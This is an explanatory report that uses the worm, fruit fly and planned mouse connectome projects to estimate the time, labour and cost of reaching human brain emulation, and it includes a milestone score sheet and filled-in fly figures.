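# Using fly, mouse and human connectomes to estimate the time left to human brain emulation

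## Connectomes, brain emulation and the meaning of lead time

A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that connect them. A whole brain emulation, which is much harder to produce, is a computer model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by running the same internal causal processes. Neuroscientists have finished connectomes of a millimetre-long worm and the adult fruit fly, and they are planning one of the mouse. Nobody has a human connectome, or a model of any animal's brain that contains everything an emulation would need. But the animal connectome projects have dates, staff and budgets, and estimates of the time left to human emulation have to start from them because there is little other evidence.

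### From tissue to map

Neurons are the cells that carry signals through a nervous system. A typical neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive signals, and an axon, a thin fibre that carries signals away and can run far through the brain. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another, usually by releasing a chemical (a neurotransmitter) across a tiny gap. Synapses far outnumber neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex in which software detected 523 million synapses among roughly 120,000 neurons, or more than 4,000 per neuron.

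How fine the images must be depends on the thinnest parts of a neuron. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a workshop at Oxford, puts the thinnest axons at about 50 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) or less, along with the necks of dendritic spines, the small knobs on which many synapses sit. With voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 nanometres on a side, a 50-nanometre axon is five voxels wide and software can trace it. At 20 nanometres it is two or three voxels wide, and at 100 it shares a single voxel with its neighbours and can't be made out. The 2007 workshop settled on voxels of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by Schons, the project lead of the 2025 report, gives 10 nanometres on each side as the usual figure, and one recent experiment on mouse cortex traced neurons densely at about 20 nanometres sideways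 and 50 in depth.

Halving the side of a voxel multiplies the number of voxels by eight. Raw images of a whole mouse brain would take up about one exabyte (a million terabytes) with 10-nanometre voxels, compared with 64,000 terabytes with 25-nanometre voxels.

Making the map takes four stages, and the first is preparing and slicing the tissue. Technicians chemically fix the dead brain to preserve its structure, remove it, and cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick. At 40 nanometres a section, one millimetre of tissue yields 25,000 sections, and every axon has to be recognisable on both sides of each cut through it. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that brain-scale work would involve much larger volumes than ordinary neuroscience and allow far less damage.

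The next step is to image the tissue. Ordinary light microscopes cannot resolve anything much below 200 nanometres, so nearly all existing connectomes come from electron microscopes. The alternative is expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue in a gel until a light microscope can resolve its synapses. Because dead tissue can be stored, a laboratory can spread the imaging over years or over many machines. Electron microscope images are greyscale and show little about which neurotransmitter a cell uses or which receptors sit at a synapse. This missing information is mainly a problem for anyone who wants to run the map as a model.

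In segmentation, software aligns the images into a single volume, traces each neuron's outline through it and marks the synapses. It sometimes makes split errors, which cut one neuron into pieces and leave synapses on a detached fragment, and merge errors, which fuse two neurons and add false connections.

People then correct these mistakes by proofreading, which Schons calls the least scalable part of the process. He estimates that it takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which has longer and more numerous branches. Proofreading can lag far behind the other stages. By January 2025, the team mapping the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex had imaged and automatically traced the whole block, but had proofread just over 1,700 axons.

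### How much bigger each brain is

The sizes below come from Zanichelli and colleagues, except for the human neuron count, which comes from Schons. The human volume is the middle of the range that the report's storage estimate implies.

| | Neurons | Volume | Raw images at 10 nm, 2 bytes a voxel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | 0.002–0.006 mm³ (whole body) | 4–12 terabytes |
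| Adult fruit fly (brain) | about 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ | 80 terabytes |
| Mouse (brain) | about 70 million | about 500 mm³ | 1 million terabytes |
| Human (brain) | about 86 billion | about 1,200 cm³ | 2–2.8 billion terabytes |

The human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as the mouse brain (86 billion against 70 million) and about 2,400 times the volume (1.2 million cubic millimetres against 500), so a human neuron, with its share of the surrounding wiring, takes up about twice as much tissue as a mouse neuron. Different costs scale with different quantities. The costs of slicing, imaging, storage and the computing for segmentation all grow with volume, so multiplying a mouse imaging budget by 1,200 would pay for imaging only about half of a human brain.

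The step from fly to mouse is smaller than the step from mouse to human by neuron count, but larger by brain volume. From fly to mouse, the neuron count increases 500-fold and the volume about 12,500-fold. That increase in volume is about five times the increase from mouse to human.

Proofreading labour doesn't scale neatly with either measure, because tracing errors accumulate along the length of a neuron's branches. By Schons's figures, a mouse neuron takes 80 to 120 times as long to correct as a fly neuron. A mouse also has 500 times as many neurons, so proofreading its connectome entirely by hand at those rates would take 40,000 to 60,000 times as much labour as a fly's.

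### Emulation and simulation

For Sandberg and Bostrom, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics its internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description. They also give the distinction a mathematical form. Let the brain have a state *x*(*t*), which changes under inputs *I* by a rule *f*, and let a function *g* turn that state into outputs:

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

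A model has its own state *X*, rule *F* and output function *G*. It simulates the brain if it produces the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain if *F* is also the same rule as *f* when each state of the model is paired with a state of the brain. This second condition rules out models that produce the right outputs only through a clever choice of *G*.

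Even a circuit of three neurons can behave chaotically, so the smallest difference in starting state would make a perfect model diverge from the real brain. Sandberg and Bostrom argue, however, that real brains work despite considerable noise, so a model whose errors are smaller than that noise would be practically indistinguishable from one of the ways the original brain might have behaved.

Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction between simulation and emulation and tie it to "a chosen level of biophysical detail". Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may write convincingly in the diarist's voice, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably make up an answer, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there is none. "Simulation" is used loosely. Schons told the Allen Institute, a research non-profit,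 that language models are brain simulators "in a sense", but he rejects that label in his own essay. He doesn't call them emulations in either place.

Nobody knows what level of detail brain emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from abstract modules of thought down to quantum interactions. Most of their workshop's participants expected to need something between level 4, a network of spiking neurons, and level 6, which adds ion channels, membrane voltages and the concentrations of chemicals in each part of the cell. Emulation depends on an assumption they call scale separation, which is that below some level the fine detail stops affecting the behaviour above it, just as a program does not depend on the motion of individual electrons in a chip. If brains have no such level, emulation is infeasible, however good the connectome.

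### What an emulation needs

An emulation needs a connectome, functional recordings and a fitted model. The connectome supplies the wiring. Functional recordings are measurements of the activity of individual neurons in a living animal. The model is a set of equations, one or more for each neuron, with adjustable values such as the strength of a synapse or the time a cell takes to recover after firing. Schons counts 100 to 10,000 such values in even a simple model neuron. Fitting means adjusting these values until the model's activity matches the recordings. Researchers then test the model on recordings they held back, and connect it to a simulated body to see whether it behaves like the animal.

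The 2008 roadmap divided the work differently, into scanning, interpreting the scan and running the model, and its plan depended on deducing what each neuron does from the scan. Zanichelli and colleagues treat recording neural activity as a separate capability, partly because nobody has yet shown that this deduction works. Recording is also harder to scale than mapping. No team has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution, and the most recorded in a mouse is about one million of 70 million neurons.

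Zanichelli and colleagues also define a minimal brain emulation, which has only what a model needs to count as an emulation. They mark its requirements on seven scales that run from pure simulation to full emulation.

| Scale | Bottom | Part of the way up | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Random or artificial | Statistical rules from detailed biological data | Complete connectome with verified synapses |
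| Neurons covered | Small circuit | Whole brain | Whole body |
| Cell types | One | Several subclasses | Diverse, possibly including non-neuronal cells |
| Plasticity (change with experience) | None | Synapses that strengthen or weaken with use | Growth and pruning of connections |
| Detail of each neuron | Average firing rates, no spikes | Single points that spike | Many compartments per cell |
| Neuromodulation (slower chemical signalling) | None | Several interacting systems | Interacting systems with feedback |
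| Time resolution | None, or only "before" and "after" | Fine enough for spikes | Microseconds |

They count a model as "whole brain" once it includes at least 90% of the neurons. Faithfulness is measured separately, by how closely the model's predictions match a living animal. Schons gives a shorter list: a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with that activity. He says no existing model, including those of the worm, has all of these.

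### Lead time

Lead time is the number of years from now until the first working human emulation, under a stated level of funding. Funding must be part of the definition because money speeds up some kinds of work more than others. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that a rich sponsor can buy more machines if the obstacle is scanning throughput or computing power, but investment does much less to close gaps in the understanding of neurons.

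"Working" also needs a definition. Sandberg and Bostrom rank achievements by level. The lower levels are a parts list of the brain, a complete scan and a database that combines the two, none of which they count as an emulation. The higher levels are a model with a substantial range of the brain's basic activity, such as sleeping and waking states, then one with the full behaviour and learning capacity of the species, then one recognisable as a particular individual. The species-level model is the sensible reading of "first working human emulation". Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, since their makers will almost certainly have to pool data from many brains.

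A human connectome would fall short of a human brain emulation, so the time left until a connectome is different from lead time, the time left until an emulation. If an emulation requires a connectome, the connectome must come first, but how much earlier is an open question.

People ask about lead time partly for scientific and medical reasons and partly because of artificial intelligence. Some propose developing human emulation before artificial general intelligence (a system that can match people across most intellectual work), hoping that a mind copied from a human brain would share human values more reliably than one built from scratch. Schons says that a similar hope first drew him to the subject, but that the speed of AI development has since made him less sure of it. The proposal makes sense only if the lead time is short enough or sponsors could make it so. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote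 in 2008 that human-level AI would remove some of the reasons for emulating brains, though it might also speed up the neuroscience.

### The 2008 roadmap's stages

Using smaller brains to judge progress toward human brain emulation is an old idea in this field. Sandberg and Bostrom divided the work into two phases. Researchers would first find the right level of detail and build an automated pipeline from tissue sample to running model, then apply that pipeline to larger and larger brains. They would start with an animal whose nervous system has a fixed number of cells, such as the worm, and move on to an invertebrate that learns, such as a snail or an insect. With the invertebrate, they would train the animal before scanning it, then check whether the emulation still responds as trained. A mouse or rat would show that the method works on mammalian anatomy, and a larger mammal would show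 how well it preserves memory, skills and individuality, before researchers attempt a human.

All of these stages are emulations, but the fly and mouse results that people now cite as milestones are connectomes. The gap between the two can be long. The worm has had a published connectome since 1986, and the roadmap's first stage has still not been reached.

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that the time between animal and human emulations depends on which capability matures last. If it is computing power, emulations of steadily larger animals should appear one after another, giving plenty of warning before the human one. If it is scanning throughput, the pace depends mostly on how much anyone will pay for scanning. If it is image interpretation or knowing how to model neurons, the scanners and computers may already be available when that problem is solved, and progress from simple to complex brains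 could be sudden. In that case, a long wait for the first animal emulation would be poor evidence that the human one will take long to follow.

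## Scoring a milestone: completeness, start date and cost

Announcements of a finished connectome usually give one date and one neuron count, which isn't enough to compare two projects. One team may have pieced together a whole nervous system from several animals, while another mapped a single animal's brain and left most of its neurons uncorrected. One may count its years from the first grant and the other from the first image. To use milestones as evidence, a forecaster needs to record completeness, dates and costs the same way for each one.

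The worm *C. elegans* is a good practice case because its mapping project ended long ago and other teams have since checked the results. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist in Cambridge, England, wanted to know how genes build a nervous system and how the nervous system produces behaviour. In 1969 he hired John White to run the mapping. One technician, Nichol Thomson, cut worms into sections about 50 nanometres thick and photographed them with electron microscopes. Another, Eileen Southgate, printed the photographs and traced neurons through them. White, Southgate and colleagues published the result in 1986 as *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*.

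### Completeness

There is no agreed share of an animal's neurons that a map must include. Zanichelli and colleagues set a 90% threshold for a "whole brain" model, but the online edition of their report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), requires 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. The 1986 worm map by White and colleagues falls between these thresholds, with 282 of the hermaphrodite's 302 neurons, or 93%. It leaves out the 20 neurons of the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, which Albertson and Thomson had already described in 1976. Recording the percentage and the publications it rests on is safer than recording a pass or a fail.

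The share of neurons that people have proofread is a separate entry. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, counts a neuron as reconstructed only after someone has traced it in full, identified all its synapses and corrected the software's mistakes. For the worm the share is effectively 100%, because people did most of the tracing, on about 8,000 prints. They labelled each fibre from print to print until every cross-section had a label, then followed each fibre again and listed its synapses. Each synapse should have been listed twice, once for each cell it joined, so the team rechecked any listed only once.

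Most of the team's errors were human mistakes, typically swapping two labels along a featureless bundle of fibres. The next most common cause was fibres that ran almost parallel to the cut and so had blurred outlines. Dirty or missing sections caused the fewest errors. The team found errors by looking for improbable results, such as a fibre with two cell bodies or none, or a neuron on the left that did not match its partner on the right. This works because the worm's body is so regular, but it is less likely to catch errors that preserve the symmetry.

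Independent evidence also supports the accuracy of the tracing. In the 1990s biologists learned to make neurons fluoresce in living worms, which shows each neuron's shape. Emmons (2015), in *The beginning of connectomics*, says that a comparison with the 1986 map found one tracing error. That comparison tested the paths of the fibres, not the lists of synapses.

Synapses need their own entry because, with split errors, a map can include nearly every neuron but miss a large share of the connections. White and colleagues list about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells. They describe these as most of the identifiable synapses in a typical worm, so the entry is "most" rather than a percentage.

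Each milestone's entry should also record whether the map shows one individual. The worm's map combines several animals, because none of Thomson's series of sections covered a whole nervous system. The team joined four overlapping series from different animals by matching up the neurons in the overlaps, and used a fifth, from a larva, to check the nerve ring, the dense tangle of fibres in the head. The map is supposed to be of a hermaphrodite, the worm's self-fertilising sex, but one of the four series came from a male. It supplied neurons from a stretch of the body that the team had not reconstructed in any hermaphrodite.

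Sources disagree even on the number of animals. Zanichelli and colleagues count all five as part of the composite and list one larva among them, while WormAtlas' *Neuronal Wiring*, a page of an online reference on the worm's anatomy, lists two. Splicing was possible because individual worms are so alike that a neuron in one has an obvious counterpart in another. It would fail in any animal whose neurons can't be paired up like this.

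Maps also differ in whether they cover the whole nervous system or only the brain. The worm's map covers the whole nervous system, including the motor neurons that drive its muscles. A brain-only map leaves those out, which matters for connecting a model to a simulated body.

Finally, the record should state whether the map labels cell types and neurotransmitters. White and colleagues sorted the neurons into 118 classes by shape and connections, so the worm scores well on cell types. The map has no neurotransmitter labels because it comes from electron micrographs. They could suggest the transmitter for some motor neurons by analogy with *Ascaris*, a parasitic worm a hundred times longer, whose neurons are large enough for electrical recording.

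### The clock

A project can start with the first work on methods, tissue preparation, the first image or the first day of proofreading, and end with a preprint, a data release or a journal paper. The worm project has several possible start and end dates.

In 1963 Brenner asked a colleague in Berkeley for a culture of *C. elegans*, and Thomson tested whether its neurons would show up clearly under the electron microscope. White arrived in 1969. Parts of the map were published before the whole. *The Structure of the Ventral Nerve Cord of Caenorhabditis elegans* (White, Southgate and colleagues, 1976), submitted in September 1975, covered the nerve cord that runs along the belly. The full manuscript reached the Royal Society in August 1984. The journal's editor agreed within a month to take it, but at 450 pages it was 350 over the limit and would cost more than £17,000 to print. It appeared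 in 1986.

| Start | End | Years | Neurons per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963, Brenner requests the worm | 1986, journal publication | 23 | 13 |
| 1963, Brenner requests the worm | 1984, manuscript submitted | 21 | 14 |
| 1969, White joins | 1986, journal publication | 17 | 18 |
| 1969, White joins | 1984, manuscript submitted | 15 | 20 |
| Manual work on the images only | | about 10 | 30 |

The ten years in the last row is Schons's round figure. The choice of dates alone changes the project's apparent speed by a factor of 2.3. Emmons uses the 15-year figure, as does the Simons Foundation (2021) in its history of the project.

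Those 15 years included work besides mapping. Brenner had hoped that a computer could do the tracing, and the laboratory bought a room-sized machine called the Modular I. White first had to write an operating system, a text editor and a disk filing system for it. The team also built a tablet for tracing cell outlines, and a device that aligned the micrographs and copied them onto film so that they could be projected onto the tablet one at a time. The system eventually ran, and White wrote his doctoral thesis on it, but its 64 kilobytes of memory were too little for the job. White and Southgate did most of the reconstruction by hand. The group also examined about 30 strains of mutant worm with abnormal movement, and Thomson cut sections of those too.

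Lack of money seems to have delayed the mapping very little. The laboratory's funder, Britain's Medical Research Council, let it work without periodic reviews, and Emmons says that the staff felt limited pressure to publish. The only clear delay over money came at the end, when the laboratory had to wait for funds to cover printing.

Waiting for better methods can delay a milestone by many years, as it did for the map of the male worm's tail. Albertson traced much of the tail in the 1970s, and his group published a partial reconstruction in 1980. Emmons and his colleagues resumed the work in 1999, when computers had become powerful enough, and published the finished map in 2012. That was 32 years after the partial map, but Emmons says the work itself took two years "once the software was in place".

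He compares those two years with the "over a decade" that such work had taken before, which makes the improvement look larger than it was. The two years exclude the time spent writing the software. Thomson had also already cut and photographed the sections, and Albertson had annotated nearly all of them. The original project's years include that work. Zanichelli and colleagues credit later tracing software with speed-ups of several orders of magnitude. Those must refer to single steps of the work, because the drop from 15 years to two is only about sevenfold, even in a comparison that favours the software.

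The best main duration for comparing projects runs from the start of work on a particular map to the day outsiders can use the corrected data. For the worm, the closest match is 1969 to 1984. The Cambridge group shared its findings on connections with other laboratories before publication, so specialists could use them before 1986. Time spent waiting for money should be recorded separately from time spent waiting for methods, because extra funding mainly shortens the wait for money.

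### The cost ledger

A connectome's published cost may leave out large expenses. For example, a university may already own the microscopes, volunteers may do some of the proofreading, and a technology company may lend its engineers. The cost ledger should therefore have separate lines for equipment, imaging, computing, paid proofreading, volunteer proofreading, donated engineering and the development of methods. It should list labour in person-years as well as money, since wages differ between countries and decades.

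Unpaid work should be counted at a stated hourly rate. Schons's budget for a mouse connectome assumes that employing one person costs $150,000 a year, or $75 an hour for a 2,000-hour year. At that rate, 1,000 hours of volunteer proofreading would be recorded as $75,000. A cost line with no information should read "unknown", because readers can easily mistake a blank for zero.

The ledger should also separate first-of-a-kind cost from marginal cost. Schons attributes the difference mainly to microscopes, which a project can reuse for the next brain. His mouse budget has $150–250 million for infrastructure and $30–90 million for each connectome. A single connectome would therefore cost $180–340 million, while ten would cost $45–115 million each. Estimates of cost per connectome should include the number of connectomes that share the equipment.

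First-of-a-kind cost goes with the long clock, which includes method development, and marginal cost goes with the short clock. A record that pairs either cost with the other clock does not describe any actual project.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, which comes to about $5 million for 302 neurons. Their figure covers preparing and slicing the tissue, imaging it, tracing the neurons and checking the result.

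A rough count of the labour gives a sum similar to the $5 million estimate. If White, Thomson and Southgate had all worked full time on the map from 1969 to 1984, they would have spent 45 person-years on it, or about 300 hours per neuron. At $150,000 a person-year, that is $6.75 million, or about $22,000 per neuron. But Southgate joined only when the tracing was being done by hand, and the other two had other duties. If the three averaged half their time on the map, the total falls to about $3.4 million, or $11,000 per neuron. The $5 million estimate lies between these figures and is probably right to within a factor of two at present-day employment costs. Most of it would be wages.

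The $5 million estimate for the worm, a first-of-a-kind project, probably leaves out much of the development cost. The stages that Zanichelli and colleagues list don't include development, so the estimate probably excludes the Modular I, the years spent programming it and the search for a suitable animal. It may also exclude the work on the pharynx by Albertson, who was a visiting scientist. A later project that reports its development spending in full will therefore look more expensive relative to the worm than it should. The later fall in cost per neuron is large enough to show despite these omissions, but its exact size depends on them.

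For a long time there was no marginal cost for the worm connectome, because nobody made a second complete map. Emmons attributes this to the enormous effort that the first map took. Researchers did repeat parts of the map. Hall and Russell (1991), in *The posterior nervous system of the nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, reconstructed the tails of two more worms, with 40 neurons in each, and compared their synapses with those in the Cambridge map.

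### What later worm connectomes changed

Richard Durbin, then a doctoral student, began revising the 1986 map almost at once. He re-examined the data and drew up revised tables of connections for the nerve ring. His thesis, *Studies on the Development and Organisation of the Nervous System* (1987), analyses the central nervous systems of two of the worms separately instead of merging them into a typical animal.

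The largest revision came in 2019, more than 30 years after the first hermaphrodite map, when Steven Cook and colleagues published new maps of both sexes. Scientific American's *Worm Wiring Diagram May Help Us Understand Our Own Nervous System* describes them as the first complete wiring diagram for both sexes of any animal. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the new maps corrected errors in the earlier one and gave each connection a strength, measured by the number of consecutive sections its synapses spanned. Simulating the worm requires those strengths, because you can't infer much about how strongly one neuron affects another from which neurons touch.

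In 2021 Daniel Witvliet and colleagues published connectomes of worms at different stages of development and found that some chemical synapses differ between genetically identical animals. The 1986 team had called their map a reasonable picture of a typical hermaphrodite, a description that has held up well for the neurons and their shapes but less well for individual connections. A completeness score should therefore carry a version and a date, with separate entries for neurons and synapses.

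The same criteria reduce the number of worm connectomes. Schons counts nine more since the first. Zanichelli and colleagues describe about ten datasets that cover only the worm's brain or its main region of connections, one near-complete map that omits the pharynx, and two maps of whole animals, both from 2019. If a milestone had to be a whole nervous system from a single individual, the worm's date could move from 1986 to 2019. Even the 2019 maps would need checking against their source images, because newer maps often reuse old images. Emmons's group, for example, based its 2012 map of the male tail on micrographs Thomson had made decades earlier.

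### The score sheet

The blank sheet below has one line for each entry. The dates and costs should refer to the same version of the map as the completeness entries.

| Entry | What to record | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Completeness** | | |
| Neurons included | Percentage of the animal's total, and the publications it rests on | |
| Neurons proofread | Percentage that people have checked and corrected | |
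| Synapses attached | Percentage with a known neuron on both sides | |
| Individuals | One animal or a composite; number, age and sex | |
| Extent | Whole nervous system, brain only or part of a brain | |
| Labels | Cell types; neurotransmitters; connection strengths | |
| Version | Date of the map, and later corrections | |
| **Clock** | | |
| Start | Method development; tissue preparation; first image; first proofreading | |
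| End | Preprint; data release; journal paper | |
| Main span | Start of work on this map to release of corrected data | |
| Waiting | Years lost to lack of money; years lost to lack of methods | |
| **Cost** | | |
| Equipment | Price, and number of connectomes that share it | |
| Imaging | Money and microscope-years | |
| Computing | Segmentation and storage | |
| Paid proofreading | Money and person-years | |
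| Volunteer proofreading | Hours, and the price put on them | |
| Donated engineering | Person-years, and the price put on them | |
| Development | Money and person-years spent on new methods, including failed ones | |
| First-of-a-kind cost | Sum of all the lines above | |
| Marginal cost | The next connectome of the same species, with equipment and methods in place | |

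## What the fruit fly and larval zebrafish connectomes took

Four large proofread maps cover all or part of the adult fruit fly's brain. The first, the hemibrain (2020), covers about a third of a female's brain by volume. FlyWire (2024) covers a whole female brain. Two more maps, one of a female and one of a male, appeared in journals in 2026 and also cover the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. The fly is therefore the best available test of whether mapping a species again takes less work than mapping it the first time.

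### The female brain

The FlyWire map shows one adult female fly. Davi Bock's laboratory took the 21 million images, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026), and published them in 2018. Software traced the neurons, and since 2019 a consortium of neurobiologists, computer scientists and proofreaders has corrected the tracing on a shared online platform, also called FlyWire. The map in the main papers, published in *Nature* in October 2024, has 139,255 proofread neurons and about 50 million synapses.

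FlyWire took at least six years, counting the slicing and imaging, most of which was done before 2018. Counting only from the start of proofreading, it took about five.

Proofreading took about 33 person-years. At 2,000 hours each, that is 66,000 hours, or about 28 minutes for each of the fly's 139,255 neurons. This is within the 20 to 30 minutes that Schons gives for a fly neuron. At his price of $150,000 a person-year, the proofreading cost about $5 million, or $36 per neuron.

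The hemibrain needed much more labour per neuron. Google made it with the Janelia Research Campus, a Howard Hughes Medical Institute laboratory in Virginia. Janelia's *Unveiling the Biggest and Most Detailed Map of the Fly Brain Yet* (2020) reports 25,000 neurons and more than 20 million connections. The usual figure for its proofreading is 50 person-years, or four hours per neuron. That is plausible given Janelia's staffing, since the proofreading team grew to nearly 50 people over four years. Steady growth from zero would give about 100 person-years, some of which probably went to other work.

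The drop from four hours to 28 minutes per neuron is more than eightfold, but part of it comes from which neurons each map contains. The hemibrain has 18% of the brain's neurons in a third of its volume, so its average neuron has nearly twice as much tissue to check. At the hemibrain's rate per unit of volume, a whole brain would have taken 150 person-years, whereas FlyWire took 33. By that measure, labour fell by a factor of four to five.

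FlyWire's largest omission is the nerve cord, which contains the motor neurons for the legs and wings. The two maps that include the cord have 160,000 to 167,000 neurons, so FlyWire has about 85% of the neurons in a fly's central nervous system. It meets a 90% threshold for a whole brain but not for a whole nervous system.

Splicing in another fly's nerve cord, as the worm team spliced together data from different worms, would not fully fix this. In *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) matched neurons between the male map, FlyWire and an earlier map of a male's nerve cord. About a third of the ascending neurons, which carry signals from the cord to the brain, had branches in the brain too small to match confidently with FlyWire's.

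### How Janelia and Google mapped the male

The male fly map has 166,691 neurons and covers the brain, the nerve cord and the neck that joins them. To make it, Berg and colleagues dissected hundreds of five-day-old males, examined 44 of the specimens closely with X-rays, and chose the best. Choosing from hundreds of specimens is cheap with flies, expensive with mice and hardly possible with human brains.

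They then cut the tissue with a heated knife into 66 slabs, each 20 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) thick. An ion beam shaved about 8 nanometres off the face of a slab, an electron microscope photographed the fresh surface, and the cycle repeated until the slab was gone. Seven microscopes imaged all the slabs in 13 months, or about 7.6 microscope-years.

Imaging took much longer than the microscopes' scanning speed suggests. At 3 million voxels a second, the 160 trillion voxels in the final volume would take only 1.7 microscope-years to scan. Milling accounts for some of the difference, and the 13 months may include idle time. About a third of the imaged volume also contained no tissue. A forecast based on a microscope's rated speed should allow for similar losses. At the pace these machines achieved, a mouse brain would take about 70,000 microscope-years, so a mouse project needs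 much faster imaging.

Google's software first traced the neurons with a flood-filling network, which starts at one point inside a neuron and works outwards to its edges. Twenty-nine proofreaders then spent three years correcting the result. They attached stray cell bodies to their main fibres and cut apart neurons that the software had merged. Next they joined the large branches into recognisable cells. For the smaller fragments, they answered yes-or-no questions about whether two touching pieces belonged together, and followed loose pieces until they reached a neuron. Finally, they checked whole neurons for mistakes, often comparing them with others of the same type.

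Berg and colleagues estimate from edit logs and task records that the team's work came to 44 person-years, or about 32 minutes per neuron. The Medical Research Council's Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, where White and colleagues mapped the worm, co-led the project. Its *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* describes the 44 years as the human labour that the reconstruction required. That is accurate for proofreading but too low for the whole project, because it leaves out Google's engineers, the people who built the microscopes, and probably the neuroanatomists who sorted every neuron into a type. Berg and colleagues' paper has more than 100 authors.

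### When the male project started

Estimates of how long the fruit fly connectome took range from four to eighteen years. The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* says the map took about four years, which matches 13 months of imaging plus three years of proofreading. Virtual Fly Brain's *The history of fruit fly connectomics at Janelia* (2026) dates the start to 2008, when Janelia launched its fly project. Janelia then spent nearly a decade making its microscopes reliable enough to run for months without a gap in the images.

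The best start date for this map is probably July 2020. Berg and colleagues give the specimen's internal label as Z0720-07m, and the first digits look like a month and year. Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025) announced the map on 6 October 2025, and the preprint that month came with downloadable data. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published the final version in *Cell* on 3 September 2026.

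| Start | End | Years | Neurons per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, Janelia launches its fly project | September 2026, journal publication | 18 | 9,000 |
| 2008, Janelia launches its fly project | October 2025, data release | 17 | 10,000 |
| July 2020, probable date of the specimen | October 2025, data release | 5 | 32,000 |
| Imaging and proofreading only | | about 4 | 41,000 |

The choice of dates changes the apparent speed by a factor of more than four, compared with 2.3 for the worm. The main span is about five years, but the cost of a first-of-a-kind project should be compared with the 17-year span.

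In January 2020, Janelia said it was on track to finish mapping the entire fly nervous system by 2022, two to three years away, but the map took nearly six. The team had just finished the hemibrain and was already imaging a male fly, so inexperience can't explain the delay. Janelia expected to finish that imaging by the end of 2020. If the label means July 2020, the finished map comes from a different male, and starting again would account for some of the delay.

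Better methods saved far more labour than time. Gerry Rubin, who ran Janelia, estimated at the start that tracing every neuron in the fly brain would take 250 people two decades, or 5,000 person-years. (Janelia says that he meant tracing by hand, while *The Most Complete Brain Map Ever Is Here*, a magazine article on the hemibrain, applies the figure to an early improvement on hand tracing.) For the 100,000 neurons he expected, that is 100 hours per neuron, about 190 times the labour per neuron that the male map took. But 250 people starting in 2008 would have finished in 2028, three years after the male map came out. This comparison slightly understates the time saved, since the hand tracers would also have had to wait for images. Even so, it suggests that a hundredfold fall in labour need not shorten the wait by as much.

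### How complete the male map is

The male map includes nearly all the neurons in the brain and nerve cord. Software found 141,780 neuron nuclei in the images, and 98.9% of them belong to a proofread neuron. The map has 166,691 neurons in total, and the others are mostly sensory neurons whose cell bodies lie outside the brain and nerve cord.

This connectome is much less complete when measured by synapses. The software found 46 million sending sites and 312 million receiving sites, because one sending site in a fly usually faces several receivers. Proofread neurons account for 94% of the sending sites but only 42% of the receiving sites, which tend to sit on thinner twigs that software and people lose track of more easily. A connection is useful only if both ends belong to known neurons, which is true of 40.1% of connections.

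This percentage also explains why accounts of the map give different totals. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026), Google's announcement of the map, reports 125 million connections, which is 40.1% of 312 million. The New Indian Express reports more than 300 million, which is every connection the software detected.

Synapse detection finds about 81% of the synapses in the tissue, and about 82% of what it finds is real. If the missed synapses are spread evenly, the finished map shows the neurons at both ends of about a third of the true connections.

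The loss is less damaging than it sounds, because strong connections have many synapses and usually survive losing some. Berg and colleagues found that a connection between two cell types in the male needs more than 10 synapses to have a 90% chance of appearing in the female too. Connections above that threshold make up about a fifth of all connections but contain 90% of the synapses. Weak connections vary even within one animal, and about 60% of those with a single synapse on one side of the brain are absent on the other.

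Synapse counts from different maps also need adjusting before comparison. Berg and colleagues multiply the male's counts by 0.581 to make them comparable with FlyWire's, so a typical connection has about 1.7 times as many synapses in the male map. Differences in the images and the detection software probably explain at least part of this. Models of both flies built from the raw counts would have much stronger connections in the male, perhaps for no biological reason.

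A program predicted the male map's neurotransmitter labels from subtle differences in the tissue around each synapse. The team trained it on cell types whose transmitters laboratory experiments had identified. It chooses among seven transmitters at each synapse, and each neuron is labeled with the one predicted most often across its synapses. The final labels leave out its serotonin and octopamine predictions because the team had too little data to check them. The software searched only for the structures of chemical synapses, so the labels and synapse counts don't include gap junctions, which the 1986 worm map did.

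### The score sheet, filled in

The dollar figures use Schons's price for a person-year and cover proofreading alone.

| Entry | Female brain (FlyWire) | Male brain and nerve cord |
|---|---|---|
| **Completeness** | | |
| Neurons included | 139,255, about 85% of the central nervous system | 166,691, nearly all |
| Neurons proofread | All those counted | All those counted |
| Synapses attached | About 50 million; share similar to the male's or lower | 125 million, 40.1% of those detected |
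| Individuals | One adult female | One five-day-old male |
| Extent | Brain only | Brain and nerve cord |
| Labels | Cell types; predicted transmitters for most neurons | 11,691 cell types; predicted transmitters |
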